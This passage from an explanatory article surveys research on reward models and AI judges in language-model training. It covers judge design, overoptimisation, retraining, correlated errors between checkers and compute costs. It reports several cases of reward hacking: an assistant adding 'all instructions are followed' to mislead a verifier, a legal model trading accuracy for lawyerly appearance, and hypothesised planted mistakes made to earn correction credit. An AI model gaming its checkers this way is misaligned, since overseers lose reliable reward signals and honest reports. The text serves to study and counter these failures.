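| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | High gold scores for the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each question | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | No |
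| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Yes, through the trick |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Yes |

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in assistants trained to write stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict trained the better assistant in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge trained a better assistant when it was 79.2% accurate than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

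The two studies seem to disagree about whether a judge should reason, but Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The more successful judges in each study also worked the same way as that study's gold judge, which reasoned in one case and gave only a verdict in the other, so part of each result may reflect this similarity. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the stories, it chose those from the assistants trained with verdict-only judges in just 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

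### Retraining the checker on fresh answers

The usual fix is to collect the assistant's latest answers, label them and retrain the checker on them. In the opening example, if retraining cut the share of errors the checker misses from 50% back to 10%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would return to 2.6%.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of retraining with small models. Each round brought the reward model closer to the gold model, but the gains shrank after the third, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. This roughly fits a prediction by Gao and colleagues that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds 0.29βd.

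The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every earlier round and restarting the assistant from its original version each time. Assistants that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Developers who discover the problem late may therefore have to discard some of the assistant's training as well as replace the checker.

Collecting more labels also brings slowly diminishing returns. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable improvement grows roughly with

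√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. If K is not the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, so 100 times as much data increases the achievable improvement by only about 22%. If K is already larger than log M, letting the assistant drift further adds nothing and risks overoptimisation.

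Retraining cannot correct a flaw in what the checker is asked to look for. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on medical and scientific questions against verifiers with written criteria. With weak verifiers, the assistants earned credit for meeting only part of a criterion or for implying something they should have stated. Stronger verifiers greatly reduced this. But where the criteria left out important kinds of failure, verifiers using them preferred the trained assistant to the original, while judges without the criteria preferred the original.

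### When the checker has the same blind spots

The fresh answers need correct labels, especially those with errors that the current checker misses. Using a second model to label them helps only if it detects some of those errors.

Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same errors. In the opening example, adding an independent second checker would reduce the 20 accepted wrong answers to 2, while adding one that misses the same errors would leave all 20.

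Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

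Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A more accurate checker from another company may therefore be less independent than it appears.

These figures measure how often models give the same wrong answer, not how often they overlook the same flaw in another answer. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring the second by marking each model's answers against those of another model, the judge. Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions wrong and the judge gets 50 of the same questions wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 50, the judge accepts 30 wrong answers. At the chance rate, it would accept about 17.

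Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, and some especially overrated models from their own company. This resembles self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, but extends to related models. Shared mistakes alone can cause this, even if the judge does not recognise or prefer a familiar style.

Adding a different kind of checker may also help little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, on tasks with written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and combining the two brought only small gains. Shared training data could explain this, but so could disagreement among the human raters, because two correct judges appear to make the same mistake when the human label is wrong.

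### Amplifying the assistant's own errors

Training can make an assistant's errors more common when the checker is built from the same model. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong year for a battle in 60% of its answers. A checker built from the same model is likely to favour the wrong year too, so training makes that answer more common. If developers then build the next checker from the new assistant, that checker will favour the wrong year even more strongly.

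Harmless habits can spread in the same way. In a story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the assistant and the judge started from the same 4-billion-parameter model. When the assistant's rating from the gold judge peaked, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. The researchers did not test whether a judge from another model family would have prevented this.

One safeguard is evidence that does not come from a model, such as the result of running a program or looking up a source, because it can supply knowledge the model lacks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with written feedback, concludes that a model's own critique cannot supply such knowledge.

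Tools have limits too. Tayal and colleagues note that a model may receive an accurate error message and still blame the wrong line of code. Many requests have nothing to run, and a search can miss an obscure fact or return a popular mistake. But these failures have different causes from the assistant's own errors, so outside evidence is a better first check on code and factual claims than a second model. A second model is more useful for questions of judgment, where there may be nothing to look up, but developers should measure how often its errors overlap with the assistant's.

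### Answers that only look careful

An assistant can also learn to make its work look careful. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which presents a benchmark and training method for following instructions, reports that during development the model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the verifier. The researchers trained the verifier further and gave it two extra criteria that told it to look for such tricks. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

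*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose training reward rose while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and their score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

A written explanation can also improve only in appearance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which changing a model's prompt raised the measured match between its explanations and the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording, and the defects it reported were no more likely to be real. Training could have the same effect if it rewarded critiques for resembling human ones.

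*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying how such habits develop. Researchers give a verifier a known bias and watch whether the assistant exploits it.

### Needless doubts and planted mistakes

People discussing these methods on online forums have suggested that an assistant might add needless phrases such as "wait, let me verify that", or make easy mistakes on purpose to earn credit for correcting them.

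Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models' later reflections rarely changed the answer, which is good evidence of needless checking. But training can produce this even when no checker rewards it, because a reward for the final answer also reinforces any unnecessary checks in a successful solution. A checker that gave credit for visible checking would reinforce them further.

Making deliberate mistakes increases an assistant's reward only if a correction earns more than a correct first answer. Suppose a correct first answer earns 1, a visible correction earns 1.2, and an unfixed error earns 0. An assistant that could have answered correctly would then earn more on average by making a deliberate error if it can fix that error more than 83% of the time.

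In ordinary chat training, the reward for a reply usually affects only that reply, so correcting a mistake doesn't encourage the earlier message that contained it. One forum hypothesis describes a way around this:

1. The assistant writes practice conversations, some of which contain small mistakes.
2. A judge gives high scores to later replies that correct those mistakes.
3. Developers train the assistant on the replies with the highest scores.
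4. If the assistant's habit of correcting small mistakes goes along with a habit of making them, the next set of conversations contains more mistakes to correct.

This is possible in principle, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it in a chat assistant. The closest measured cases are the deliberately wrong answers from Qiu and colleagues' models and the false verdicts from Jiang and colleagues' model. Both groups avoided these failures by rewarding each step separately.

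Developers can look for planted mistakes by tracking the accuracy of first attempts. If the assistant is planting mistakes, its first answers should get worse while its final answers stay the same or improve. SCoRe's results show little sign of this, because first-attempt accuracy rose in mathematics and fell by only two problems in programming.

### The cost of writing critiques

Even a reliable checker uses computing power that could go towards more attempts by the assistant. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and a checker of the same size writes 3,000 tokens about it. Each checked answer then takes about as much computing power as four unchecked ones. With GRPO, developers could sample 64 unchecked solutions to a problem instead of 16 checked ones. GRPO has done well with only one reward for each whole solution, which strengthens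 the case for using the computing power for more attempts.

Training against a reasoning judge takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train the assistant and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. When the judge compared answers in pairs, training took about six times as long, because eight answers to one prompt make 28 pairs.

Shorter critiques take less compute but can make the judge easier to exploit. The most thorough judge in that study wrote an average of 982 tokens before scoring an answer. A version that wrote 43 tokens led to more severe overoptimisation, and one that wrote 200 fell in between.

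The main reply to the objection is that more attempts help only if there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, this takes a simple comparison and almost no computation, so the case for extra attempts is strong. For an open-ended question, 64 answers provide no reward without a judge. Extra attempts also help little on problems where the assistant always fails, whereas feedback can produce a first success, as it did in Wu and Raghunathan's training loop.

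A checker can also be worth the compute it uses without writing at length. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter assistant trained with a 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge received a gold rating of 1630, nearly the same as the 1645 for an 8-billion-parameter assistant trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. For stories, enlarging the judge was therefore about as effective as doubling the assistant's size. The researchers did not match the runs' total compute, so the ratings do not show which change improved the stories more efficiently.
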